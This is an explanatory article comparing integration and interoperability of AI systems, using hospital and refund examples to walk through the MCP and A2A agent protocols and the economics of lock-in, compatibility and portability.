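# Interoperability versus integration of AI systems: can shared standards limit lock-in and conflict?

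## What is the difference between integrating AI systems and making them interoperable?

Interoperability and integration are two ways of getting separate computer systems to work together. Integration joins the systems into one, so that they share components, data and control and must change together, usually under a single owner. Interoperability leaves them as separate products, which their owners can change independently, and relies on agreed rules for exchanging and using information. *Reflections on the Concept of Interoperability in Information Systems* (Soares and Amaral, 2014) notes that people in defence, transport and health care have used the word "interoperability" for decades. The distinction matters for AI because AI products now do much of their work through other software. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling software tools or other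 agents, depends on the tools and agents it can connect to, and someone has to decide whether they all come from the same company.

A hospital might want its doctors to be able to type "find this patient's last kidney results and book a follow-up" and have software do both. This requires an assistant to handle the request, a tool to search patient records, and a scheduling system. The hospital can buy all three from one vendor as a single product, called a suite, or buy each from a different company and connect them. In both cases, the assistant is the orchestrator, the AI product that receives the user's request and selects the tools and agents to carry it out.

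### Three tests for any pair of systems

*Interoperability*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, defines the term in the usual way, as the ability of two or more systems to exchange information and use what they have exchanged. Definitions vary, and an IEEE standard on the term surveys more than 117 from different branches of engineering, but Soares and Amaral find both conditions, exchange and use, in most of the definitions they collected. Two programs on the same machine that never exchange information do not interoperate, and neither does an assistant that receives a laboratory file it cannot use. For integration, Soares and Amaral cite a 1997 IEEE dictionary, which describes it as merging lower-level elements into one unified, working whole.

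In a much-cited 2008 article, Chen, Doumeingts and Vernadat distinguish integration from interoperability by how closely systems are coupled. *Towards a Software Architecture Maturity Model for Improving Ultra-Large-Scale Systems Interoperability* (Ostadzadeh and Shams, 2013) restates the distinction. Loosely coupled systems exchange services over a network while each keeps its own logic of operation. Tightly coupled systems depend on each other and cannot be separated, as in a fully integrated system. Integrated systems are therefore always interoperable, but systems can interoperate without being integrated.

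To tell whether two existing systems are integrated or interoperable, it helps to ask who can change each one, whether one works without the other, and who resolves conflicts between them.

In tightly coupled software, a change to one component will probably affect others, so the parts need coordinated releases, according to CNCF's *Tightly Coupled Architecture*, a glossary entry from an industry foundation for cloud software. If the suite's vendor redesigns how it stores appointments, it has to update the assistant in the same release, and the hospital cannot install one change without the other. With three vendors, the scheduling company can rewrite its internals without a coordinated release, provided that the messages it exchanges with the other vendors' systems stay the same.

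*Cooperative Control in Production and Logistics* (2015), a survey of industrial control, distinguishes interoperable systems, which can each function alone, from integrated systems, which lose significant functionality when the flow of services stops. If the separate scheduling product fails, records search still finds the kidney results. In a suite whose parts share one database and one login, a fault in scheduling may take the search down too. The doctor's request still fails halfway in both hospitals, because it needs all the parts to work, even if each can run independently.

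People tend to overlook how integrated and interoperable systems handle disagreement. Suppose a hospital's patient record shows a visit as cancelled while its scheduling system shows it as booked. If both systems belong to one vendor's suite, that vendor's rule determines which entry prevails, and its help desk handles the problem. This is convenient, but the hospital has to accept the vendor as the decision-maker. If the systems come from different vendors, the conflict stays unresolved unless a contract or the hospital's own staff settle which system prevails. *Inter organizational System Management for integrated service delivery* (2015) states that integration implies a single system, that interoperability requires at least two, and that independent governance of the parts hinders integration.

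### Two ends of a scale

The three answers usually go together, but not always. A vendor might buy the scheduling company and leave its software alone, so that one owner settles every dispute while the two products still run separately. Or the hospital's three vendors might customise their links for years, until none of them can release an update without consulting the other two. Those products still have three owners, but they have become integrated in most of the ways that matter to the hospital.

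Interoperability and integration lie on the same scale. *Cooperative Control in Production and Logistics*, following Panetto (2007), places compatibility at the low end, where systems do not disturb each other but need not exchange anything, interoperability in the middle, and full integration at the far end. The international vocabulary standard quoted in *Interoperability (glossary)*, part of SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering, likewise defines interoperability as the "degree to which" systems can exchange and use information. The software-design site Enterprise Integration Patterns repeats the engineer David Orchard's joke that the way to make two systems loosely coupled is not to connect them, which is aimed at people who treat coupling as all or nothing.

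According to the same site, tight coupling may not be much of a problem where one party controls every component, tests them well and automates its releases. CNCF adds that tightly coupled designs are generally easier to build, though more prone to failures that spread from one component to another. A hospital can sensibly buy an integrated suite that one competent company builds and maintains.

The hospital gives up the ability to replace one system easily with another. Soares and Amaral hold that in an interoperable arrangement, any participant can be replaced by another of similar specification without harming the whole. *Cooperative Control in Production and Logistics* describes a small industrial example. A manufacturer of 3D-printed parts agreed with its academic partners to link its own production software to a forecasting prototype written in a different programming language. Before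 work on the link began, a faster and more stable version of the prototype appeared in a third language. The team connected it in a day and completed the switch in a couple of weeks. This was a single prototype with cooperative engineers on both sides, and commercial vendors may be less cooperative. For tightly integrated systems, Soares and Amaral cite Sasovova and colleagues (2001), who warned that separating them, for instance when a company sells a division, can be harder and riskier than joining them was.

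### The levels at which systems have to match

Interoperability requires more than a cable between two machines. It also has higher levels, but researchers have never agreed on a list of them. *Systems Interoperability Types* (2023), a review of earlier reviews, tabulates many competing schemes, including one that runs from "isolated" to "universal" and another based on degrees of data exchange. For AI systems, four levels matter most: message format, meaning, organisation and law.

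Two systems agree on format, the syntactic level, when each can parse the other's messages. In health care, HL7 FHIR, a shared standard for clinical data, does much of this. They agree on meaning, the semantic level, when the parsed data stand for the same thing on both sides, and failures at this level can go unnoticed. Suppose the records search returns a "last visit" date of 3 March. The records company uses that field for the day the doctor signed the notes, but the scheduling company reads it as the day the patient came in. Every message is well formed and no error appears, but the assistant books the six-week follow-up from the wrong date.

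Language models cope with loose wording far better than older software did. The Policy Network on AI's *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024), a draft discussion paper for the UN's Internet Governance Forum, asserts that machine learning and language processing have already improved understanding across platforms, but it offers no measurements. A model may well infer correctly what "last visit" means, but the hospital has no assurance that the next version will infer the same meaning.

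Interoperability also depends on organisation. *Defining Interoperability* (2024) separates the meaning of a message from its intended effect, which it calls the pragmatic level, and adds an operational level at which organisations provide services to one another. Both systems may treat "urgent" as "within 48 hours", but if no clinic has agreed to keep places free for urgent cases, the request will be understood correctly and still not be met. Soares and Amaral think that engineers badly neglect this level. They cite a 1998 survey by Doherty and King that attributed only 10% of failures in information-system projects to technology and the rest to social and organisational causes. The figure is old and covers such projects in general, so it is weak evidence about AI connections, but it is believable that social and organisational problems cause more failures than technology does.

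A legal barrier can block a connection even when all the other levels are settled. If the assistant's vendor processes requests in a country to which the hospital may not send patient records, the hospital cannot use the link even though it works. The Policy Network on AI recommends that governments screen their laws for such barriers, and expects coherent legislation to make the semantic and technical levels cheaper and quicker to settle. A related idea is regulatory interoperability, in which different legal systems accept the same standards, tests or certificates while keeping their own laws. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the counterpart of technical interoperability.

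These levels also apply to the suite. Its own components can misinterpret "last visit" just as easily, and it is also subject to privacy law. But one vendor can decide the format and the meaning itself, while three vendors have to negotiate them.

### Standards and the number of connections

Vendors can negotiate in pairs how their systems will connect, or they can all adopt a standard. An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement and that no company can change alone. A specification that one company publishes and controls is not an open standard, even if anyone may implement it. A protocol is a standard that fixes which messages two systems exchange, in what form and in what order.

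A common standard can reduce the work of connecting AI systems. Suppose that 10 AI applications each need to reach 20 tools. If every pair needs its own connector, developers must write 10 × 20 = 200 connectors. If every application and tool implements one shared standard, they need to write only 10 + 20 = 30 implementations. Adding a twenty-first tool would then take one new implementation instead of ten new connectors. Automation World's *enterprise integration evolves to services* describes the earlier practice of linking business software in pairs, known in the trade as "spaghetti integration", in which each added application needed a custom interface for every program it had to connect to.

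Connecting *m* applications to *n* tools takes *mn* separate connectors or *m* + *n* implementations of a shared standard, so the standard means fewer pieces of work whenever (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) is greater than 1. For the hospital alone, which has one assistant and two tools, the standard would mean three implementations instead of two connectors. The saving arises across the market, where the scheduling company sells to customers with ten different assistants and would rather write its side once. An individual buyer may therefore see little reason to insist on a standard, even though buyers as a group would gain from one.

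The count also treats all pieces of work as equal, but a general standard can take more effort to implement than a narrow connector. And 30 implementations help only if they follow the same version and attach the same meaning to the fields. *Cooperative Control in Production and Logistics* reports that shared formats in manufacturing tend to be either too simple for the world they describe or so expressive that they turn into programming languages, which too few people adopt. The systems can then do together only what all of them support. The suite's vendor doesn't have this limit, since it can invent whatever private format its own parts require.

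### Who connects to whom, and what can leave

*Mandated interoperability in digital markets* (2023), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes vertical interoperability, which links complementary products, from horizontal interoperability, which links competing ones. In its email examples, Outlook users can write to Gmail users (horizontal), and an iPhone can run either company's email app (vertical). The hospital assistant's link to the scheduling system is vertical because the two products complement each other. A horizontal link would let a rival company's assistant take over a half-finished request, or let the hospital's scheduling system exchange bookings with a competing system at a nearby clinic.

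Companies have different incentives to create vertical and horizontal links. A vertical link usually makes both products more valuable to users. A horizontal link can do that too, but it also exposes each company's customers to the other's product, and Ofcom observes that some firms will lose customers as a result. The distinction between the two kinds of link is less stable in AI than the email examples suggest. If the assistant's vendor launches its own scheduling tool, the independent scheduling company still complements the assistant but now also competes with its vendor, even though the link between their products hasn't changed.

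Connecting AI systems also does not determine what a customer or developer can take with them when they change suppliers. Xie (2026) distinguishes access openness, technical interoperability and economic portability in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, an economic model of companies that host other firms' AI agents. Access openness means whether outsiders may build on a platform at all. Portability is the ability to move data, settings, memory or a track record from one supplier to another in usable form.

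Access, a common standard and the ability to move accumulated data can each exist without the others. The assistant's vendor could admit every scheduling company that writes to its private interface, without any common standard. If all the products used a shared protocol, a newly bought assistant could exchange messages with the scheduling system immediately, but it would lack the old assistant's record of each clinic's booking preferences. Xie notes that current agent protocols, such as MCP and A2A, make requests readable across systems but do not carry over a reputation or a user's permission to move the memory. The vendor of a suite closed to all outside tools could still promise the hospital an authenticated export of everything the suite has accumulated, and accept such exports from others. An export is useful only as far as the next supplier accepts it, so Xie models the receiving platform's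 decision separately. The distinction between the three does not depend on the model's assumptions about how platforms and developers behave.

Ofcom ranks the technical options from least to most open: one-off data downloads, bridges and proprietary interfaces between particular services, and common standards adopted across a whole market. It warns that these categories are simplified. For example, continuous, real-time data transfer already requires shared formats, so it involves a degree of interoperability.

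### The two claims

People want interoperability partly because they hope it will reduce lock-in, which means staying with a supplier or standard because switching costs are too high, even when a better one exists. Switching costs are the money, time, data or reliability a user loses by changing supplier. Ofcom gives three reasons why users of poorly connected services find it hard to leave. They value the other people on the service, which is a network effect; they value complementary products that work only with it; or the provider holds their data. A hospital could easily have all three problems, with neighbouring clinics on the same suite, a billing add-on that works with nothing else, and five years of the assistant's memory on the vendor's servers. It might reduce these problems by multi-homing, which means using several competing suppliers at once, if it can afford to.

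Shared standards are said to limit lock-in by letting customers, and whole countries, replace one part of an AI system and keep the rest, so that they don't depend on one supplier. The hospital can measure its lock-in by how much it would cost to replace the assistant while keeping records search and scheduling in place.

The claim about conflict is that shared standards make rivalry between companies and between states less dangerous, though its advocates seldom say so this directly. The Policy Network on AI comes close when it calls interoperability among AI systems and governance frameworks key to collaboration and consensus, but rivals can agree on a great deal and still threaten one another. The claim doesn't apply at the scale of a single hospital, because it is about whether a common standard would change how companies and governments use their ability to seriously harm each other.

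## How do open protocols let AI agents use tools and work with one another?

Many connections between AI agents and other software now use one of two published protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects one agent to another, including agents belonging to different companies. In Ofcom's terms, MCP mostly makes vertical links, while A2A can also make horizontal ones. An industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, has overseen MCP since December 2025.

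Handling a refund can use both protocols. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $48 order never arrived. The shop has an AI support agent, but its order records are in a separate system and an outside company handles its billing. The support agent can look up the order through MCP, then use A2A to ask the billing company's agent to return the money.

### Reading the order through MCP

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, here the support agent's software. It holds the conversation with the customer, calls the language model and controls which connections are allowed. For each outside system, the host creates a client, a connector that communicates with exactly one server. An MCP server is a program that offers particular data or functions, either on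 the same machine or across the internet. The shop's order system has one server, and its parcel tracking could have another.

The host is usually also the orchestrator. Under the specification's design principles, the host keeps the full conversation, each server receives only the context it needs, and no server can see into another. This protects the customer by keeping a payment complaint from the parcel tracker, which doesn't need it. It also lets the host's owner accumulate the whole history, while each tool supplier gets only fragments.

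Client and server exchange messages in JSON, a text format made of labelled fields, and they have to agree on a version of the protocol and on its optional features. In versions from before July 2026, the client opened a session with a handshake, and a session number tied every later request to the copy of the server that had issued the number, according to the release-candidate announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). Now every request carries the protocol version and a list of the client's features, so any copy of the server can answer it. A busy shop can therefore run ten copies and spread requests among them.

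If a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server does not support the version a client requests, it returns an error listing the versions it does support. The client can retry with one of those. If it supports none of them, it can report the problem to the user, according to the protocol's official versioning page. The client can also check first with an optional call, `server/discover`, which returns the server's supported versions, features and name. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify this name and that clients should not rely on it for security decisions. Two products that support MCP can still fail to connect if one supports only the new versions and the other only the older ones that use a handshake. The specification calls software that supports both kinds "dual-era" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

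Once the client and server have a common protocol version, the client can request a list of what the server offers. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) distinguishes tools, resources and prompts by who decides to use them. The model chooses a tool, which is a function such as looking up an order. The application attaches a resource, which is background material such as the shop's returns policy. The user picks a prompt, a ready-made template such as "summarise this complaint", perhaps from a menu. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The model chooses among tools based largely on their descriptions.

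Suppose the order server lists a tool named `get_order`, with the description "returns the status and price of an order". The model selects it, and the client sends a request. Without its housekeeping fields, the request looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_order",
    "arguments": { "order": "A-1001" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the order and returns a result:

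```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "structuredContent": {
    "order": "A-1001",
    "status": "lost in transit",
    "price": 4800,
    "unit": "US cents"
  },
  "isError": false
}
```

The host passes this to the model, which can now determine that the parcel went missing and that the customer paid 48 dollars. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also lets a server publish a schema for its outputs and recommends that clients check results against it. This check catches a missing price or a word where a number belongs.

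Calls do not always finish in one step. If the server needs the customer's postcode before releasing the order, it returns a request for it, and the client repeats the original call with the postcode attached. If the model enters the order number in the wrong format, the server returns a text explanation so that the model can correct the number and try again. The new version has no sessions, so for work that takes several calls, such as filling a shopping basket, the server issues a handle, an identifier that the model passes back each time. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it leaves the design of that check to the application's developers.

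The shop will not want its order server to answer just anyone. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, and for servers on the web it sets out a procedure based on OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons:

1. The client sends a request without credentials. The order server refuses it and points to an authorisation server, which handles logins.
2. The client opens a login page in a browser, where an employee of the shop signs in and approves the access.
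3. The authorisation server gives the client an access token, a string that the client attaches to every later request.

The token can allow some actions and not others. If it only allows the support agent to read orders and the agent tries to change one, the order server can refuse and name the missing permission. The client can then ask the employee for approval. The order server must also reject any token that an authorisation server issued for use with another server.

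### Handing the refund to another company's agent

The billing company could offer refunds as another MCP tool, and that might be enough for simple refunds. A2A is meant for work in which the other side makes its own decisions, asks questions or takes several days. This distinction is less sharp now that an MCP extension called Tasks lets a server take on a long job and answer later requests about its progress. The protocols still differ in what they let the caller see. An MCP server publishes its tools, but A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller gets no access to its tools, memory, model or internal plan, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to A2A.

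The billing company publishes an Agent Card, a short file at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's name and abilities, the address for messages, and how to authenticate. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a developer reference, also includes a call that returns an extended card only to authenticated callers. The billing company could use it to keep the details of its services from strangers.

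After reading the card, the support agent sends a message. A2A messages consist of parts, which can hold text, files, links or structured data:

```json
{
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "message": {
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Please refund this order. The parcel was lost." },
      { "data": { "order": "A-1001", "amount": "48.00", "currency": "USD" } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The billing agent opens a task, A2A's unit of work, which has its own identifier, a current state, a history and eventually results. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page on tasks defines the states. A "working" task is in progress. A task is interrupted when its state is "input required", meaning the agent needs more information, or "authentication required". It ends when it is completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A failed task has ended in an error, perhaps because the bank's system was down, and the support agent could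 reasonably try again. The billing agent rejects a task when it decides not to perform it, perhaps because the order is too old. Sending the request again would be pointless, so the support agent should tell the customer or bring in a human colleague.

Suppose that the billing agent starts work and then needs to know whether the customer wants the money on the original card or as store credit. It sets the task to "input required" and sends the question. The support agent asks the customer and replies under the same task identifier. It can check on the task whenever it likes, keep a connection open for updates, or register an address to which the billing agent sends notifications. When the refund has gone through, the task looks like this:

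```json
{
  "id": "T-77",
  "state": "completed",
  "artifacts": [
    { "data": { "refund": "R-552", "amount": "48.00", "currency": "USD" } }
  ]
}
```

An artifact is whatever the task produced, in this case a receipt.

The shop never learns which model the billing agent runs on, whether it used MCP to reach the company's ledger, or whether a clerk approved the payment by hand. The billing company learns only what the support agent sent. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this arrangement "opaque execution". It lets either company replace the software behind its agent without consulting the other, but the shop has to trust the billing agent's "completed" message until the money reaches the customer's account.

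The two agents still need to use the same version and the same way of carrying messages, since the specification allows several. Version 1.0 of A2A renamed the operations and states used in the 2025 version, according to a comparison by the Agentic AI Foundation, and the card now lists an address for each supported way of connecting. Companies that upgrade at different times will run a mix of old and new agents for a while, and they need software to translate between them.

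### Proposals for neighbouring problems

Other groups have proposed formats for problems related to tool calls and task handovers. Some of these formats are now part of MCP or A2A, and others remain separate. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that a working group is still developing server cards, which would help software find tools by describing an MCP server to software that has not yet connected to it.

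| Problem | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a tool server and learning what it offers | MCP server cards | In development within MCP |
| Passing messages between agents | IBM's Agent Communication Protocol | Merged into A2A in 2025 |
| Showing that a user authorised a purchase | Agent Payments Protocol (Google), which uses signed "mandates" | Separate, for use alongside A2A and MCP |
| Telling coding agents how a software project works | AGENTS.md, a plain text file kept with the project's code | Separate, but under the same foundation as MCP |
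| Showing buttons and forms inside an AI application | MCP Apps | Official MCP extension |

Extensions are optional. If the order server presents its refund form through MCP Apps, a host without that extension can still call the server's tools but cannot show the form.

### How much people use them

Most published adoption figures measure how available MCP is rather than how much it is used. Its main software kits, which developers use to build clients and servers, had close to half a billion downloads a month in July 2026, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A company's automated systems may download the same kit many times a day, so this number is far larger than the number of developers or connections. More than 10,000 public MCP servers existed by December 2025, according to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* on the Japanese technology site @IT, but a public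 server may have no users. The same article lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg as members of the foundation that took over MCP. Their membership suggests that they want a say in the protocol, but doesn't show how much traffic they send through it.

Figures for actual use are fewer, and they come from companies with an interest in the protocol's success. In September 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise* reported that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January. Without the January number, the volume could be large or small. The same announcement reports more than a million MCP calls in a single month for Resend, an email service for developers. At Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries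 each month, according to its director of AI strategy in the July release announcement.

According to @IT, Pinterest reports that its MCP tools run about 66,000 times a month and, by its own estimate, save about 7,000 hours of work. That is a little over six minutes per call, which is plausible for looking something up.

People clearly use MCP in real work, and increasingly so. It is harder to tell how much of that work crosses company boundaries, because these figures include calls a firm makes among its own systems. None of the figures covers A2A, so they can't be used to estimate how often one company's agent hands a task to another's.

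### What the protocols leave open

Every message in the refund had the right form and arrived where it should, but the two companies would still have to settle several matters that neither protocol decides.

One question is whose authority the support agent acts on. MCP's authorisation assumes that a person approves access in a browser. Soria Parra and Delimarsky, MCP's lead maintainers, note that a growing share of callers are agents that run in the cloud for a user who isn't present, or that pass part of their authority to other agents. They want a standard way for servers to recognise such agents and have made it a priority for coming releases. In the refund example, an employee allowed the support agent to read orders, and the customer asked for money back, but neither authorised the billing company to pay. The support agent's credentials may prove that the request comes from the shop's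 system, but not that the shop's managers would have approved this refund.

The July release tightened the checks on logins. When a reply identifies the authorisation server that sent it, clients must now verify that this is the server they meant to use. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that companies need to identify and validate such trust relationships explicitly. For the refund, the shop and the billing company could sign a contract that lets the support agent request up to 100 dollars without further approval. This would work, but it would bring back some of the one-to-one negotiation that a common standard was supposed to avoid.

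The protocols also don't ensure that two agents use a term in the same sense. Angie Jones, who heads developer experience at the Agentic AI Foundation, described a hypothetical refund at a conference in Tokyo in September 2026, which @IT covered in *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所*. The order data correctly recorded 4,800 cents, but the model passed the number to the refund tool without the unit, so the customer received 4,800 dollars instead of 48.

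The same slip could happen between the shop and the billing company. The order server returns the price and its unit in separate fields, and the model has to convert the amount before it writes to the billing agent. If it copies 4800 and adds "USD", the message is still valid A2A and would also pass a schema that requires a number. The billing company could prevent the loss by publishing a precise rule for amounts, or by refusing any refund larger than the original payment. Neither protocol supplies these remedies, which depend on people who understand refunds. Jones's version involved only one agent and its tool, so a suite from a single vendor could make the same mistake.

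It is also unclear who would pay for the mistake. Jones asked her audience to choose a culprit from the team, the software that runs the agent, the model, and the tools and data. Most chose the team. She replied that the model had done it, but that the team has to bear the consequences because it is responsible for building a system that catches such errors. This is a sensible answer when there is one team, but the refund involves two, and both could be held responsible. The shop's model sent the wrong amount, and the billing agent paid out a hundred times the price of the order without checking. The companies would have to divide the missing 4,752 dollars according to their contract or, failing that, a court ruling.

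The protocols can help provide evidence. MCP now specifies how to label records so that investigators can trace a request from the host through the server to the systems behind it, and an A2A task has a history. But the billing agent's internal steps are private by design, so the shop may need the billing company's cooperation or a legal order to see them.

The last gap, which Xie identified, is that neither protocol carries over a reputation or the permission to move an agent's memory. If the shop changes billing companies, it loses whatever the old agent had learned about which customers claim too many refunds. The Agent Card can't replace a track record, because the agent's owner writes it. If a new billing agent had an excellent record at fifty other shops, its owner could say so on the card, but the shop would have to check the claim some other way.

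### Replacing the model

The shop can test how portable its setup is by replacing the language model inside the support agent with one from a rival AI company and keeping everything else.

Much of the arrangement stays the same. The order server needs no changes, because it communicates with the client, not directly with the model. The new model gets the same list of tools, the access tokens still work, and the billing company doesn't have to do anything. Without a shared protocol, the shop might have had to adapt every connector to the new supplier's format.

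MCP covers the link between the application and its tools, however, and the application still reaches the model through whatever interface the model's supplier provides. Several things can therefore break:

- The shop's developers have to adapt the code that calls the model, unless they already use software that translates between suppliers.
- The new model may interpret the same tool descriptions differently. It might look up the customer instead of the order, or drop the word "cents" where the old model kept it.
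- Instructions that developers adjusted over months to suit the old model may work less well with the new one.
- Memory that the old supplier stored on its own servers, such as a customer's preference for store credit, stays there unless the supplier offers an export and the new one can read it.
- Earlier test results no longer apply. If the old model made two errors in 1,000 trial refunds, the shop has to repeat the trial before it lets the new one work unsupervised.
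- Unfinished work can get lost. MCP handles and A2A task identifiers may exist only in the conversation, and if the host doesn't pass the old conversation on, the new model has no way to ask about a refund that is still pending.

The July 2026 release of MCP may, over time, add another tie to a model supplier. It deprecates sampling, a feature that lets a server use the host's model to write or analyse text. Sampling will still work for at least a year, but new software should not adopt it. The maintainers recommend that servers connect directly to a model supplier instead. An order server that follows this advice has its own link to a particular supplier, and the shop cannot change that link by choosing a different model for its support agent.

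The result also depends heavily on who owns the host. Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, told the Tokyo conference that the harness matters more than the model. The harness is the software around a model that routes tool calls, stores memory and enforces permissions. According to @IT, Gilbert said the same model can produce entirely different results on the same task with a different harness. If the shop runs its own host, it keeps its tool routing, memory and permissions when it changes models. If the support agent is a feature of the model supplier's product, the shop loses the host along with the model. It then has to reconnect each server, and its employees have to approve access again. Any form or long-running task that relied on an extension works only if the new host supports that extension.

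## When does compatibility loosen lock-in, and when is integration better?

Economists studied lock-in long before AI agents existed, usually in terms of compatibility, which means that customers can use different firms' products together. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models markets in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as with a computer that attracts more software as more people buy it. It can also come through service, because more mechanics know how to repair a popular make of car.

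### One hundred clinics

Suppose that 100 clinics in a region use AI assistants to exchange referrals and bookings. Eighty use an established company's assistant, 20 use a newcomer's, and the two assistants can't exchange anything. Over the length of a contract, each clinic gains $500 for every other clinic it can reach. A new clinic would gain 80 × $500 = $40,000 from joining the established company's network and 20 × $500 = $10,000 from joining the newcomer's. To win that clinic, the newcomer has to make up the $30,000 difference with a better product, a lower price, or both.

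If the two assistants become fully compatible, the new clinic can reach all 100 other clinics, whichever assistant it buys. Both networks are then worth 50 to it, so the gap of 30 disappears.

For a clinic that already uses the incumbent's assistant, leaving would also cost 15 in retraining, lost settings and rebuilt workflows. Before compatibility, the entrant had to beat the incumbent by about 45 to attract this clinic. Afterwards it still has to beat the incumbent by 15, because a shared message format doesn't transfer the clinic's own settings. Portability might reduce the switching cost to 5 if the clinic could export its settings and the assistant's memory in a form that the entrant accepts.

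These numbers are invented, and a constant gain of 0.5 probably exaggerates the gap. Katz and Shapiro assume that each additional user adds less than the one before. Most clinics refer patients to a few neighbours, so they may gain very little from the eightieth clinic on a network.

The example also shows why the incumbent may resist compatibility, which makes its assistant worth 10 more to a new clinic but the entrant's worth 40 more. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. In their model, total sales are higher under full compatibility than under any partial arrangement, so customers gain. The firms can't capture all of that gain, so they may reject a worthwhile standard.

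Expectations matter too. In the model, a firm can charge a price of

*p* = *A* + *v*(*y*) − *z*

where *A* is the most that any customer would pay for the product without a network, *v*(*y*) is the value of the network that customers expect the firm to have, and *z* is the total sales of all firms. Two firms with identical products can therefore charge different prices. If customers expect one of them to dominate, they will pay more for its product, it will sell more, and the expectation will come true. With full compatibility, *y* is the same for every firm, and the model has only one outcome, in which they all sell the same amount.

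An incumbent's power to block compatibility depends on how the products become compatible. A common standard needs the consent of every firm that joins, so the incumbent can veto the standard unless the others pay it to agree. An adapter doesn't need the incumbent's consent because one firm can build it alone. Katz and Shapiro give the example of Honeywell, which in the 1960s wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM machines.

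### Competing for customers before they commit

Competition can be strong even when products are incompatible. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this research, point out that firms compete hard for customers who will later find it difficult to leave. Both assistant companies know that whichever wins the new clinic can later charge it up to 15 more than a rival would. Each might therefore offer 15 off the first contract, and over two contracts the clinic would pay about as much as it would without lock-in. This competition can even be fiercer than between compatible products, because customers who all want to join the winning network care less about small differences between products.

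Early discounts seldom fully make up for the high prices that follow. Low prices followed by high ones lead customers to use too much at first and too little later, and companies may spend the future profit on marketing instead of discounts. With network effects, the discounts may also go to the wrong people. The first clinics to join get them because their choice decides which network wins, while clinics that open five years later pay the higher prices. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them, and that firms probably choose incompatibility too often.

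Switching costs leave some room for small entrants. If the incumbent has to charge everyone the same price, it may prefer to keep that price high and earn more from its 80 existing clinics, leaving new clinics to the entrant. A rival that needs 40 clinics to cover its costs benefits much less, because it has to persuade existing customers to switch.

Compatibility may also make it harder to switch products, a risk its supporters tend to miss. Suppose that some clinics pay for both assistants so that they can reach all the other clinics. Once the assistants connect, these clinics can save money by canceling one subscription, but they will no longer have staff who know the second product, so leaving the first becomes harder. Horizontal interoperability can thus reduce multi-homing, and Ofcom notes that cheap multi-homing may keep a market contestable even without interoperability. Vertical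 interoperability should have the opposite effect, because a clinic that can attach the same records system to two assistants pays less to run both.

### What ties people to an AI assistant

AI assistants may not have network effects like those in the clinic example. Someone who uses an assistant to draft letters gains nothing directly when a neighbour buys the same one. The clinics gain only because their assistants interact, and there are no good figures on how often agents from different companies interact.

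Indirect effects are more plausible, since developers prefer to build tools for the assistant with the most users. But a shared tool protocol weakens this effect. Katz and Shapiro observe that the number of people who own one brand of stereo doesn't affect how many records its owners can play, because every brand plays the same records. Much like a record, a server that follows MCP can work with any assistant that supports the protocol, as long as the server avoids extensions that only some assistants support. The service effect probably remains, because it is easier to hire people who already know the popular product.

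Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to check it will become scarce. They expect companies able to certify results to enjoy a newer kind of network effect, in "trusted outcomes". A billing agent with a million audited refunds might attract more customers and so build an even longer record. If this forecast from a theoretical model is right, the track record, which no protocol yet carries, will become one of the most valuable things to take along when changing supplier.

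The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that their colleagues are too quick to see network effects, and that ownership and contracts can resolve many of them. For example, a hospital group with 5,000 employees can choose one assistant for all its staff, so it doesn't need to guess which one they will adopt, and it can negotiate a price that reflects their number.

Most users today, then, probably stay with an assistant mainly because they would have to replace its memory, workflows and tuning if they left. If the gain per fellow user in the clinic example were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the network gap would be 3, while the switching cost would still be 15. Compatibility between assistants would then remove only 3 of the 18 that keeps an existing customer from switching. Portability would matter much more, and its importance would grow because the memory grows with every month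 of use.

### Letting AI agents do the moving

AI agents might themselves make it easier to switch suppliers. In their position paper *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) argue that agents can act as universal adapters. An agent can read the documentation of two systems, match their fields, and write the code that translates between them. Where a service offers no interface for software, the agent can click through its website as a person would. The user could then move to a new supplier, or use several at once, without paying for months of engineering.

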